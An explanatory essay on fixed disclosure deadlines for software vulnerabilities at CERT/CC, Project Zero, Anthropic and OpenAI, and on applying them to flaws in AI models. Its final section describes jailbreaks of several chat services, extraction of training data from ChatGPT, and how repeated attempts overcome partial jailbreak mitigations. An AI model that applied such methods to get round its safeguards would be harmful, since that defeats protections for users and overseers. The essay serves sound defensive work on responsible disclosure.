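# Fixed deadlines for disclosing software vulnerabilities, and their use for flaws in AI models

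## How a fixed disclosure deadline works

A vulnerability is a defect in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private files or take over a machine. The vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the product, fixes the defect by releasing a patch, which users then install. The person who finds the vulnerability often doesn't work for the vendor, but for a university, a security firm or a competitor, and has to decide whom to tell and when. Finders usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell the vendor privately and later publish the details, on a schedule that the two agree on or that the finder announces.

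The disclosure window is the time between the private report and publication. It has a fixed deadline if the finder sets its length in advance, whether or not the vendor agrees. The best-known length is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, has applied it since the team started in 2014. In November 2026, Project Zero and the AI company Anthropic both announced shorter windows because AI models now find and exploit vulnerabilities too quickly for the old ones. The question of whether a deadline can also work for flaws in the AI models themselves is newer and harder.

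Deadlines grew out of a dispute about secrecy. If the finder stays silent until a fix exists, attackers learn nothing from the finder, but the vendor has little reason to hurry. Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and Project Zero (2019) found the results unsatisfactory because many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Such delays are dangerous because attackers often find the same bugs. Publishing at once gives the vendor every reason to hurry, but until the patch arrives, every user is exposed to anyone who can read the report. A deadline is a compromise that gives the vendor secrecy for a limited time.

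### Forty-five days, then ninety

An early and influential version came from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University. The center has passed vulnerability reports between finders and vendors since 1988, according to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Hernan (2000) told a security mailing list in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that, from October 9, 2000, the center would publish the vulnerabilities it received 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch was available. *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (Luening, 2000) reported the policy the day it took effect. The center would still not publish exploits, the code that shows how to attack a vulnerability, according to Government Technology.

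The 45-day rule survives almost word for word in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, along with its exceptions. CERT/CC may publish earlier if a flaw is being actively exploited or poses an especially serious threat, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or a core component of an operating system. It also negotiates other dates with vendors and may decide not to publish at all, so 45 days is a strong default rather than a firm commitment. The center's staff think 45 days is already tough for a large organization and that a shorter limit "won't realistically help the problem." They also think total silence backfires, because people who find bugs and see no orderly way to report them publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

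Google's Project Zero team wanted a more mechanical rule. Under its original policy, it published the details of a flaw after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor released a fix sooner. The same deadline applied to every vendor, including Google. When Google (2015) extended the rule to the rest of the company, it called 90 days "middle-of-the-road", between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days of the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerability reports from researchers.

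### What Project Zero changed, and why

Enforcing the deadline without exceptions soon caused problems. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that Project Zero caused some controversy by publishing flaws in Apple and Microsoft products when the companies missed the deadline. According to Grooten's *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (2015), Microsoft had a patch ready but had not yet shipped it. It is hard to see who benefits from publication at that point. Google responded in February 2015 by adding a grace period. If a vendor told Project Zero before day 90 that it would release a patch on a specific date within 14 days after the deadline, Project Zero would wait for the patch. Google also moved deadlines that fell on weekends or US public holidays.

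A second problem emerged later. A fix ended the secrecy, so if a vendor patched on day 20, the details could be published that day, before most users had installed the patch. Willis (2020), who wrote up the policy for Project Zero, also complained that vendors in a hurry were "papering over the cracks", which let attackers revive an old exploit with small changes, and that vendors found it hard to predict when the team would count a bug as fixed, especially if they dealt with more than one of its researchers. The 2020 trial addressed these problems by publishing details on day 90 regardless of when the patch came, unless both sides agreed to publish earlier. A vendor could therefore give users more time to install a patch by releasing it sooner.

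Vendors mostly did not take up the offer. A year later Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long they took to develop patches, and they still objected that details appeared before most users had updated. Project Zero responded with "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to develop a patch and, if they met that deadline, gave users a further 30 days to install it. Any grace period counted toward the 30 days, so if a vendor released a patch on day 100, Project Zero would publish the details on day 120. Willis conceded that this was a step back for defenders, who would wait longer for information they use to test patches and detect attacks. But he expected Project Zero to shorten both periods soon, probably to "84+28" in 2022 (deadlines set in multiples of seven days rarely fall on a weekend). Instead, "90+30" remained in place until November 2026.

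The 30 extra days were meant to cover the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users. In July 2025 Willis described a delay that comes before this gap. When a chip maker fixes a driver, for example, phone makers have to build the fix into their own updates before phone owners can install it. They cannot plan for a fix they do not know is coming. Project Zero therefore began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the vendor and product affected, the date of the report and the date the deadline would expire. The notices gave no technical details, and Willis expected them to be of no use to attackers.

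That expectation looks less certain now than it did in 2025. In October 2026, developers released urgent patches for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) relays an account from Dan Lorenc, head of the software supplier Chainguard, who said that his team used an AI model to find the same bugs the night a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. A Project Zero notice contains about as much information as that remark did. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reported a more general point from the developer Anil Madhavapeddy, that AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits. Project Zero has still kept the notices.

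Its latest revision came on November 13, 2026. Under "Full X", Project Zero publishes the details X days after it notifies the vendor, fixed or not. X is 90 now. It drops to 60 on February 2, 2027 and to 30 on January 3, 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives three reasons:

- Language models help attackers find bugs, so rediscovery (somebody else finding the same vulnerability independently) has become more likely during the window.
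- They also help attackers work backward from a patch to the bug it repairs. Silvanovich treats the time from patch to exploit as roughly zero, which would make the 30 days of extra secrecy pointless and even misleading.
- Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

The first stage, "Full 90", is close to the 2020 trial without its grace period, but the reasoning has changed. In 2020 Willis hoped that vendors would use the rest of the 90 days to get patches installed while the flaws were still secret. Silvanovich no longer believes that a flaw stays secret once its patch is out. The deadline shortens gradually as a concession to vendors, who warned that an abrupt cut would expose users while vendors were still rebuilding their processes.

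### The parts of the clock

Project Zero starts counting when it notifies the vendor, whether or not the vendor replies or agrees that the bug is real. According to its guidance for reporters, CERT/CC typically counts from the day it first tries to contact the vendor. If the count started only when the vendor replied, an unresponsive vendor could delay disclosure indefinitely.

Under "90+30", the disclosure date depended on whether a fix existed, and the team sometimes exchanged several messages with a vendor to settle that question for one bug. It is hardest to settle when the code runs on the vendor's own servers, where outsiders cannot inspect it, or when the vendor has switched off the vulnerable feature without repairing it. Under "Full X", the team still records whether a fix exists, but the answer no longer affects the disclosure date.

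On that date Project Zero makes its entry for the bug public. The entry contains the technical description that the vendor received and often a proof of concept, a piece of code that triggers the bug. The proof of concept usually falls some way short of a working attack because, as Project Zero points out, a real attack tends to need several vulnerabilities chained together, and the team typically publishes only one of them. It is doubtful how reassuring this is in late 2026, since the argument assumes that the remaining work is difficult.

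A few events can bring the publication date forward. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* shortens the deadline to seven days if there is evidence that attackers are already using the vulnerability against real users. The team may also publish early if somebody else has made the details public, and it will do so if the vendor asks. Vendors no longer have a right to delay publication.

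Disclosure can be delayed only in exceptional cases, when publication would probably cause very widespread harm that waiting would prevent. Project Zero counts five such delays in 12 years, among more than two thousand reports, so a vendor would be unwise to rely on getting one. The best known involved Spectre and Meltdown, a family of processor design flaws that stayed private for 216 days. Another involved four vulnerabilities in Samsung's Exynos modems in 2023, which stayed private for between 136 and 174 days.

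### Anthropic's two speeds

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic shortened its own disclosure windows. Its rule covers vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software, largely by running its Claude models over open-source code. For reports from January 1, 2027, the window falls from 90 days to 30 for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, instead of 45. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives much the same reasons for the change as Silvanovich did: the old norms were based on the assumptions that fixes moved at human speed and that rediscovery was unlikely.

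Anthropic's rule is more flexible than Project Zero's. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress and asks for it. The deadline for vulnerabilities under active attack is seven days, with seven more on request. If a maintainer has not answered after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but the original deadline does not change. Anthropic has not always met its deadlines. In November it admitted that some serious vulnerabilities were past the old 90-day limit and still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Such delays make a deadline somewhat less effective, because vendors hurry when they believe publication will actually happen.

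The two organizations differ most clearly on severity. Silvanovich rejects it as a basis for deadlines because a bug's severity affects how much damage an attacker can do with it, not how likely an attacker is to find it. Project Zero also has less need to sort bugs by severity, because it only reports vulnerabilities of substantial severity.

Anthropic gives no explicit reason for its tiers, but its workload may explain them. According to Anthropic's dashboard, by November 2, 2026 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Volunteers run many such projects. If they cannot fix everything in 30 days, a shorter deadline for the worst bugs helps them decide what to fix first. Tiers may make sense even if Silvanovich's premise is true, because expected harm depends on damage as well as on the chance of discovery. But if no patch arrives, the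 bugs that would hurt users most become public soonest. And since Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity, a maintainer who rates a bug below "high" gains 15 days.

### One bug under several clocks

Suppose nobody is yet exploiting a severe vulnerability, and the vendor either releases a patch on day 20 or never releases one and gets no extension. Full technical details then appear as follows.

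| Rule | Patch on day 20 | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero before 2020 | day 20 or soon after | day 90 |
| Project Zero, "90+30" | day 50 | day 90 |
| Project Zero, "Full 90" (current) | day 90 | day 90 |
| Project Zero, "Full 60" | day 60 | day 60 |
| Project Zero, "Full 30" | day 30 | day 30 |
| Anthropic from 2027 | day 50 | day 30 |

In the Anthropic row, the details of a repaired bug stay private for longer than those of an unrepaired one, which gives vendors a reason to patch before the deadline. A vendor who patches on day 29 keeps the full details private until day 59. If the patch isn't ready by day 30, the details are published while users have no defense.

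"Full 60" also rewards speed by giving users more time to install an early patch before the details appear on day 60. They have 40 days if the patch comes on day 20, but only one if it comes on day 59. Under "90+30" they had 30 days in either case, so a vendor that was going to meet the deadline anyway gave its users no extra time by finishing early. Users of slow vendors are worse off under "Full 60". A patch on day 85 would have met the old deadline, but under the new one users are exposed for the 25 days between the publication of the details and the patch.

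The two organizations disagree about how useful those days of secrecy after a patch are. Anthropic keeps 30 of them so that users can install the fix before detailed instructions for an attack are public. Silvanovich thinks attackers can get the instructions from the patch itself. There is some evidence that attackers can work quickly. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream described an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw. But that is one case, and the disclosure may have revealed more than a patch would. Silvanovich herself calls the zero-time model imperfect. Secrecy after a patch probably slows less capable attackers, but it probably does little against the best.

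### No clock at all

OpenAI is not in the table because it sets no date. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it, for example if attackers are exploiting the bug or the vendor does not act diligently. OpenAI chose not to set a date because it expected AI to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which might take longer to fix well (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). In 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same increase in bugs.

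In October 2026 OpenAI added a plan for critical flaws in software that many other products depend on. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes its five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the bug and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways around the fix. Selected organizations are then told early so they can start protecting their systems. Governments are told next, and then a wider group of distributors and operators. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance and help people install it. Access depends on an organization's protective role, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret, and the maintainers make the final decision. Unlike a fixed deadline, which sets when everyone learns of a flaw, the plan mostly determines who learns first. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers for advice on how long the window should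 be.

The plan came out of the PHP case, which supports both sides of the old dispute. One of the two flaws dated back to a security audit in 2024, and PHP's security team, which works by consensus, could not agree on a fix. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) quotes the PHP Foundation's admission that work on a fix stalled and restarted "repeatedly over months." Moussouris says the first of the new reports reached PHP on August 11, 2026. Secrecy then failed as well. On October 20 the flaws' identification numbers leaked, and PHP moved its release forward by a day. Chainguard, which had the patch in confidence, shipped it more than six hours before the agreed time on October 21.

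The patch came 71 days after the August report, before a 90-day deadline would have passed. Under "Full 60", the details would have gone online on October 10, eleven days before the patch. Under Anthropic's 2027 rule, they would have gone online on September 10, or on September 24 with an extension. These dates assume that neither organization would have made an exception for PHP.

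## Whether deadlines make vendors fix faster

The case for a deadline is that vendors otherwise have too little reason to hurry. A vendor that waits to patch a flaw saves the expense of taking engineers off other work. Most of the harm from waiting falls on users, because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. The vendor also loses some sales and reputation, but this is usually only a small part of the harm. Publishing an unpatched flaw makes attacks more likely and the delay visible, so a vendor that believes the deadline will be kept has a reason to finish before it.

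Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, turned this argument into a model. A planner acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to patch. In slightly simplified notation, the variables are:

- T, the protected period between the report to the vendor and publication
- τ, the day on which the vendor releases the patch
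- C(τ), the vendor's cost of having a patch by that day, which falls as τ gets later
- L(τ, T), the users' expected losses from attacks, which grow with each day without a patch, and grow faster after T
- λ, the share of those losses that the vendor bears, which is less than 1

The vendor chooses its patch time τ to minimize C(τ) + λL(τ, T), where C is the cost of patching, L is users' losses, λ is the fraction of those losses the vendor counts, and T is the length of the protected period before disclosure. The planner wants to minimize C(τ) + L(τ, T), which counts users' losses in full. The vendor therefore typically patches later than would be best for vendor and users together. The planner should shorten T to get the vendor to patch sooner, and sometimes the vendor then patches exactly when the protected period ends.

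Some invented figures show why. Suppose each day of delay saves the vendor $10,000 and costs users $20,000 while the flaw is secret, or $300,000 once it is public. The vendor bears 5% of users' losses. During the secret period, a day's delay costs the vendor $1,000 and saves it $10,000, so it waits. After publication, the same delay would cost it $15,000, so it has the patch ready for day T. But suppose a patch within the first month would take so much overtime that each day's delay saves the vendor $50,000. If T falls in that month, the vendor lets the date pass, and users lose $300,000 a day until the patch is out. A deadline can therefore be too short as well as too long, and nobody can use the model to calculate the right number of days until the costs are measured.

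### What publication does to patch times

The model assumes that vendors hurry once a flaw is public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected vulnerability reports. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched 137% more likely, or roughly 2.4 times as likely, to do so on any given day. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The group's journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), has a similar estimate.

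The 29-day effect is large, but it doesn't quite measure what a deadline does. Flaws did not become public at random. A finder may publish because attacks have already begun, in which case the vendor would have hurried anyway. A deadline is also supposed to work before publication, through the threat of it. That threat may not be the only reason vendors act faster. Arora and colleagues found that vendors were slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, possibly because the center had good contacts and its analysis helped vendors.

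### Project Zero's record

By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch. It therefore says that vendors fixed 95.5% "under deadline."

That percentage counts fixes in the 14-day grace period as on time. Since the grace period began in February 2015, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 vulnerabilities within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and had missed both dates for 60. Subtracting these from the lifetime totals leaves 204 earlier vulnerabilities, of which vendors missed the deadline for 35. Vendors therefore met the 90-day limit in about 83% of cases before February 2015 and 85% afterward, so by this measure any effect the deadline had came very early.

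In mid-February 2015, Google reported a steeper improvement. Vendors had fixed 85% of 154 bugs within 90 days, but 95% of the 73 bugs that were both filed and fixed after October 1, 2014. The second figure was almost bound to be high, because it left out slower cases from the same months that were still open. Any bug filed after mid-November and already fixed had taken less than 90 days.

Two tracking pages give more recent figures. For 2025, Project Zero lists 39 distinct reports, all made from June onward. Vendors fixed 37 of them, in an average of 81 days (median 75). Of the other two, one closed with no fix date, and one, in Google's Android, was overdue when Project Zero last updated the page in March 2026. One entry, for Google's Pixel phone, lists a fix time of 98 days, but its dates are 90 days apart. Going by the dates, vendors delivered 25 fixes within 90 days, eight in the next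 14 days and four later. Three of those four were for BigWave, a component of Pixel phones, and took about 200 days each.

By November 3, Project Zero's page for 2026 listed 107 reports, and vendors had fixed 57 of them in 48 days on average. That average makes the year look better than it should, because 44 other reports were still within their 90 days and the slow ones among them will raise it. The 46 reports that had reached day 90 are a fairer measure. Vendors fixed 37 of those in time and three during the next 14 days, and six were overdue. Five of the six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

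| Reports made | Number | Fixed by day 90 | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2015 | 204 | 83% | not published |
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | not published |
| 2019 to 2021, fixed bugs only | 346 | 85% | 61 |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 66% | 81 |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 80% | 51 |

The rows overlap a little, the last two are small, and their averages cover only the bugs that vendors had fixed. The 2025 row leaves out the report that closed without a fix date.

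The row for 2019 to 2021 comes from Schoen (2022), who analyzed fix times for Project Zero. The average fell from 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Much of the drop came from a mixed group of smaller vendors, whose average fell from 63 days to 29, but Schoen concedes that this may only reflect a change in which products the team tested. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux together, the average fell only from about 68 days to 59.

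Schoen also found that, across 75 bugs in three web browsers whose code is public, developers took about 9 days to write a fix and another 37 to release it to users. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, writing the fix took about 12 days and releasing it took another 61, so attackers could read the repairs for about two months before users received them. Project Zero's deadline required a patch that users could install, which put pressure on the slower stage, the release. One vendor, which the team doesn't name, doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. Another responded 40% faster to bugs in the same product over seven years.

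That last comparison is more convincing than the averages, because the product stayed the same, but it doesn't show what the vendor would have done without a deadline. Project Zero applied its rule to every vendor, so it has no control group, and vendors were improving for other reasons too. Schoen suspects that they learned from one another. The figures are also of little use for judging small projects, since Microsoft, Apple and Google received 64% of the reports in 2019 to 2021. Schoen adds that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports than on others, because the team is a trusted source and will publish if vendors miss the deadline.

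The 2026 page does contain a hint that vendors plan around the date. Of the 40 fixes for reports that had reached day 90, 15 came between day 70 and day 90 and only three came later. Many of these fixes shipped together in a few updates, though, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. If vendors do work to the date, a shorter deadline should bring many fixes forward. They fixed only 21 of the 46 reported flaws within the 60 days that Project Zero will allow from February 2027, and 15 within the 30 days it plans for 2028.

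### What secrecy is worth

A shorter deadline also leaves less time for someone else to find the flaw while users are unprotected. This matters more if flaws are often rediscovered. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for more than two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. Keeping a report secret would protect users very little if most flaws were like Heartbleed, but if rediscovery is rare, secrecy protects them well and the main reason for a deadline is to make the vendor hurry.

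Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same vulnerability. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), from the research institute RAND, analyzed 207 exploits that a private group had gathered between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's secret vulnerabilities. The average vulnerability stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years. These numbers leave out attackers who found the same flaws and also kept them secret, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher.

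In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris instead looked for duplicates among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to software makers. Two separate parties had reported the same flaw in 12.7% of cases, with rates of 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. They corrected an earlier version that had counted some duplicates produced by Google's automatic testing tools. Their rates are higher than RAND's partly because they studied popular products that many people were searching at once. Neither study directly measured the chance that a malicious attacker finds a particular flaw before the patch arrives, which is what someone setting a deadline needs to know.

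If the risk is the same every day, an annual chance p that somebody else finds the flaw corresponds to a 90-day chance of 1 − (1 − p)^(90/365). If p is 6%, close to RAND's figure, the 90-day chance is about 1.5%. If p is 50%, it is about 16%. It reaches 50% only when p is about 94%.

The risk of rediscovery probably varies over time. RAND's 90-day figure, 0.87%, is lower than the formula gives. But Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Over 6% of all the Chrome vulnerabilities were rediscovered within that month, and even a 30-day deadline would come too late for most of those.

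These estimates predate AI models that can search code for bugs. Silvanovich argues that a vulnerability reported now puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year ago. Anthropic says it is already seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Neither gives a rate, and Silvanovich offers no measurements to support the claim that attackers can now exploit a patched flaw almost at once. An increase in rediscovery is easy to believe, particularly after Chainguard rediscovered the PHP flaws overnight, but its size matters for policy. At an annual rediscovery rate of 50%, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery before the deadline from 16% to about 5.5%. Users benefit only if the vendor patches by day 30. If it doesn't, publication gives every attacker a flaw that would otherwise probably have stayed secret. Anthropic has sent thousands of reports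 to open-source maintainers, and could make the argument much stronger by publishing how often the maintainers already knew of the bug.

### The vendors' objections

Microsoft made the best-known complaint in January 2015, after Google published a Windows flaw two days before the scheduled fix, despite Microsoft's request to wait. Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) called the decision "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'." It argued more broadly that finders should wait for the fix, however long it takes, because some flaws are harder to repair than others and most users cannot protect themselves without a fix. It also said that attackers exploited almost none of the privately reported vulnerabilities before a fix was out, but a much larger share of those published early.

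Google conceded the narrow point within weeks by adding the grace period, which it has since abolished. On the broader point, Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) answered that Microsoft had forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years before. That may be fair, but it doesn't show that Microsoft was wrong. A better answer is that a vendor may not know attackers have been using a flaw, because secret attacks are hard to detect. Willis says Project Zero regularly finds that attackers had already exploited a bug it was reporting. Microsoft also allows itself to publish an advisory about another company's unpatched flaw if that company doesn't respond. So it accepts that a vendor can lose its claim to secrecy, and the disagreement is about vendors that are working on a fix slowly.

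Publishing a flaw before a patch exists can also harm the people who use the software. Project Zero maintains that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws makes no meaningful difference to attackers in the short term. It argues that anyone skilled enough to turn its reports into a working attack could find other bugs, and that a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. It also says it has seen no substantial difference in how often attackers reuse bugs published with a patch and bugs published without one.

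The argument from skill is weaker now that AI can do much of the work, and patches don't always soon follow. Project Zero reported two Pixel vulnerabilities on March 17, 2026, and Google still hadn't fixed them on November 3, 141 days after the deadline. The team can still argue that thousands of faster repairs outweigh a few dozen exposures, and it may well be right, but nobody has counted the attacks that the repairs prevented or the exposures enabled.

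Deadlines can also lead a vendor to fix a bug with a publication date before a more dangerous one without a date. Vendors raised this worry with Silvanovich in 2026, and Project Zero has long acknowledged that some vendors put its reports ahead of others. Project Zero proposes that more researchers set deadlines, so that vendors have to rank bugs by their impact and hire enough people to fix all the important ones. That works if vendors can hire, but a volunteer project with two maintainers and forty urgent reports may have no way to do so, and if every report has the same deadline, the deadlines don't help anyone decide which bug to fix first. Fix times are also weaker evidence that deadlines help if vendors fix Project Zero's bugs sooner by delaying others, because its averages then improve without users becoming any safer.

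Vendors also told Silvanovich that some of them might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. In the invented example, this happens when overtime costs more than the vendor expects to lose from publication. Shortening the window in steps should make this less likely, although Project Zero set the dates in advance, so they don't depend on whether vendors have become faster.

Rushing can also lower the quality of a patch. Willis conceded in 2020 that Project Zero's pressure for speed might be making incomplete patches more common. But when Arora, Telang and Xu let the vendor in their model choose the quality of its patch, a longer protected period did not always lead to a better patch.

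### Overdue reports

Keeping a deadline believable is difficult for the publisher. If the date passes without a patch, the threat of publication has already failed to get that bug fixed in time. Publishing will then expose users, so in each case there is a good argument for waiting a little longer. But if the publisher waits every time, vendors will notice that the deadline isn't real. Google wrote in 2015 that deadlines seemed to work "especially when enforced consistently."

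Anthropic ran into this problem with the overdue reports it admitted to in November 2026. They concerned high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic did not say how many there were. It planned to add them to its public dashboard after the maintainers' 30 extra days ran out.

The leniency is understandable, because Anthropic had sent out about eight reports for every patch it knew of, many of them to volunteers. Publishing a large batch of severe, unpatched flaws in their software would have been hard to defend. But maintainers will have had more than 120 days to fix these bugs under a policy that set a 90-day deadline. Those who receive a 30-day deadline in January will have reason to wonder whether Anthropic will enforce it. The extra time for the overdue reports ends in mid-December, and maintainers can judge by what Anthropic publishes then.

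## What changes when the flaw is in an AI model

A programmer can usually fix a software vulnerability by finding the faulty lines of code and rewriting them. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model that many products build on, learned its behavior from data and has no such lines. AI flaws, meaning undesirable behaviors or weaknesses of an AI system that are worth reporting, also go well beyond security. A model may leak private information or help a criminal, but it may also flatter its users or give bad advice to someone in distress. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that such flaws present distinct challenges and that people report harm from AI ad hoc, without the structured process that software has. Researchers have nevertheless used the 90-day deadline from software for a flaw in an AI model, and it worked fairly well.

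### Ninety days for ChatGPT

On July 11, 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities found they could make the model behind ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data word for word. Such passages can contain personal information. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand of them for about $200 (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They told OpenAI about the flaw on August 30, gave it 90 days' notice and published on November 28.

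This case was easy in some ways. The attack did not work on any other production model the group tested, so only OpenAI had to act. OpenAI also ran the model on its own servers, so it could change the model without asking users to install anything, and it did so before the deadline. A 404 Media reporter tried the attack on ChatGPT and could not reproduce it (*Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*).

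A disclosure deadline limits how long the vendor can take after a report, but not how long the finder can wait before making one. In this case, the deadline did not cover the 50 days between the discovery and the report, because it ran only from when OpenAI heard of the flaw. In early August, before the group had shared its finding, several other people came across the same behavior, though they did not realize that the text was training data.

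The repair was also incomplete. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes between patching an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it. According to Security Affairs, the researchers thought OpenAI had only patched the exploit. The model had still memorized a significant fraction of its training data, and a different attack might extract it. A reporter for The Decoder could apparently still trigger the flaw in a version of the model on Microsoft's cloud (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*).

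### Who has to be told

Many AI flaws are transferable, meaning that a flaw in one system is also present in others. Products built on the same model inherit its weaknesses, and models from different companies often share weaknesses too. People who find such a flaw often report it to a single vendor. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (2026) that they are "not looking across all the vendors."

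In January 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, a note about a jailbreak of one company's service. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. CERT/CC's next case was harder because it involved several vendors. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services vulnerable to one jailbreak and seven vulnerable to another. CERT/CC published this second note on April 25, but it had not notified all the vendors at the same time.

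| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days until publication | When 45 days would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | April 20 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | May 2 |
| X | April 8 | 17 | May 23 |

Microsoft's Copilot is also on the list of affected services, but the note gives no notification date for Microsoft.

The last column applies CERT/CC's usual 45 days to each vendor separately. In practice the center could not have kept three separate dates, because almost the same wording worked on every service and publishing the jailbreak for one vendor would have published it for all. If a single clock starts with the first notice, a vendor that the finder reaches late has less time through no fault of its own. If it starts with the last notice, each newly discovered vendor delays publication for everyone. Starting with the first notice seems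 better, because a finder who kept discovering affected products might otherwise never publish. But it is fair only if the finder looks for other affected vendors early.

It may be impossible to list everyone affected by a flaw in an AI model. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel point out that companies build AI models into products without telling the public, and they propose a center that would pass reports on to everyone affected. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) was sent in advance to every party that might be affected, even where the attack could not be confirmed to work. Sharing a report this widely makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%.

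Vendors also respond at different speeds, or not at all. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 language models and found that, for most of them, someone watching a user's encrypted traffic could identify conversations on a chosen topic with high accuracy. They began telling providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft, where both researchers work, in October. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. The researchers published in November. A 90-day deadline counted from June would have passed by the end of September, before Microsoft introduced its fix.

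Vendors may not even accept that they have a flaw. DeepSeek, the only vendor whose reply CERT/CC printed in its note on the two jailbreaks, called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability," though it promised to keep improving its model's protection. CERT/CC named DeepSeek among the affected services but recorded its status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected." Such disagreements are probably common, because AI vendors' disclosure policies rarely cover jailbreaks or hallucinations. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports this finding. A deadline that runs from notification, whether or not the vendor agrees that there is a flaw, is therefore at least as useful for AI models as for software.

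### When a model counts as fixed

A language model can answer the same request differently each time. A mitigation may therefore make a jailbreak work less often without stopping it entirely, so someone has to decide what success rate is acceptable.

Suppose a jailbreak works on 40% of tries, and the developer gets that down to 2%. The developer can accurately report a 95% reduction, but an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 64% when p is 2% and n is 50. The attacker now needs 50 tries on average instead of 2.5, which is tedious by hand but takes little effort with a script.

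To keep the chance of success in 50 tries below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per try to about 0.1%. A tester who runs the jailbreak 3,000 times without a single success can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. After 100 failed tries, the tester could rule out only rates above about 3% with the same confidence.

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from each refusal and reword the request, which makes later attempts more likely to work, while a developer can suspend an account after the first few suspicious ones. The right threshold also depends on the harm, since a 2% failure rate may be tolerable for swearing but would be alarming for help with a biological weapon.

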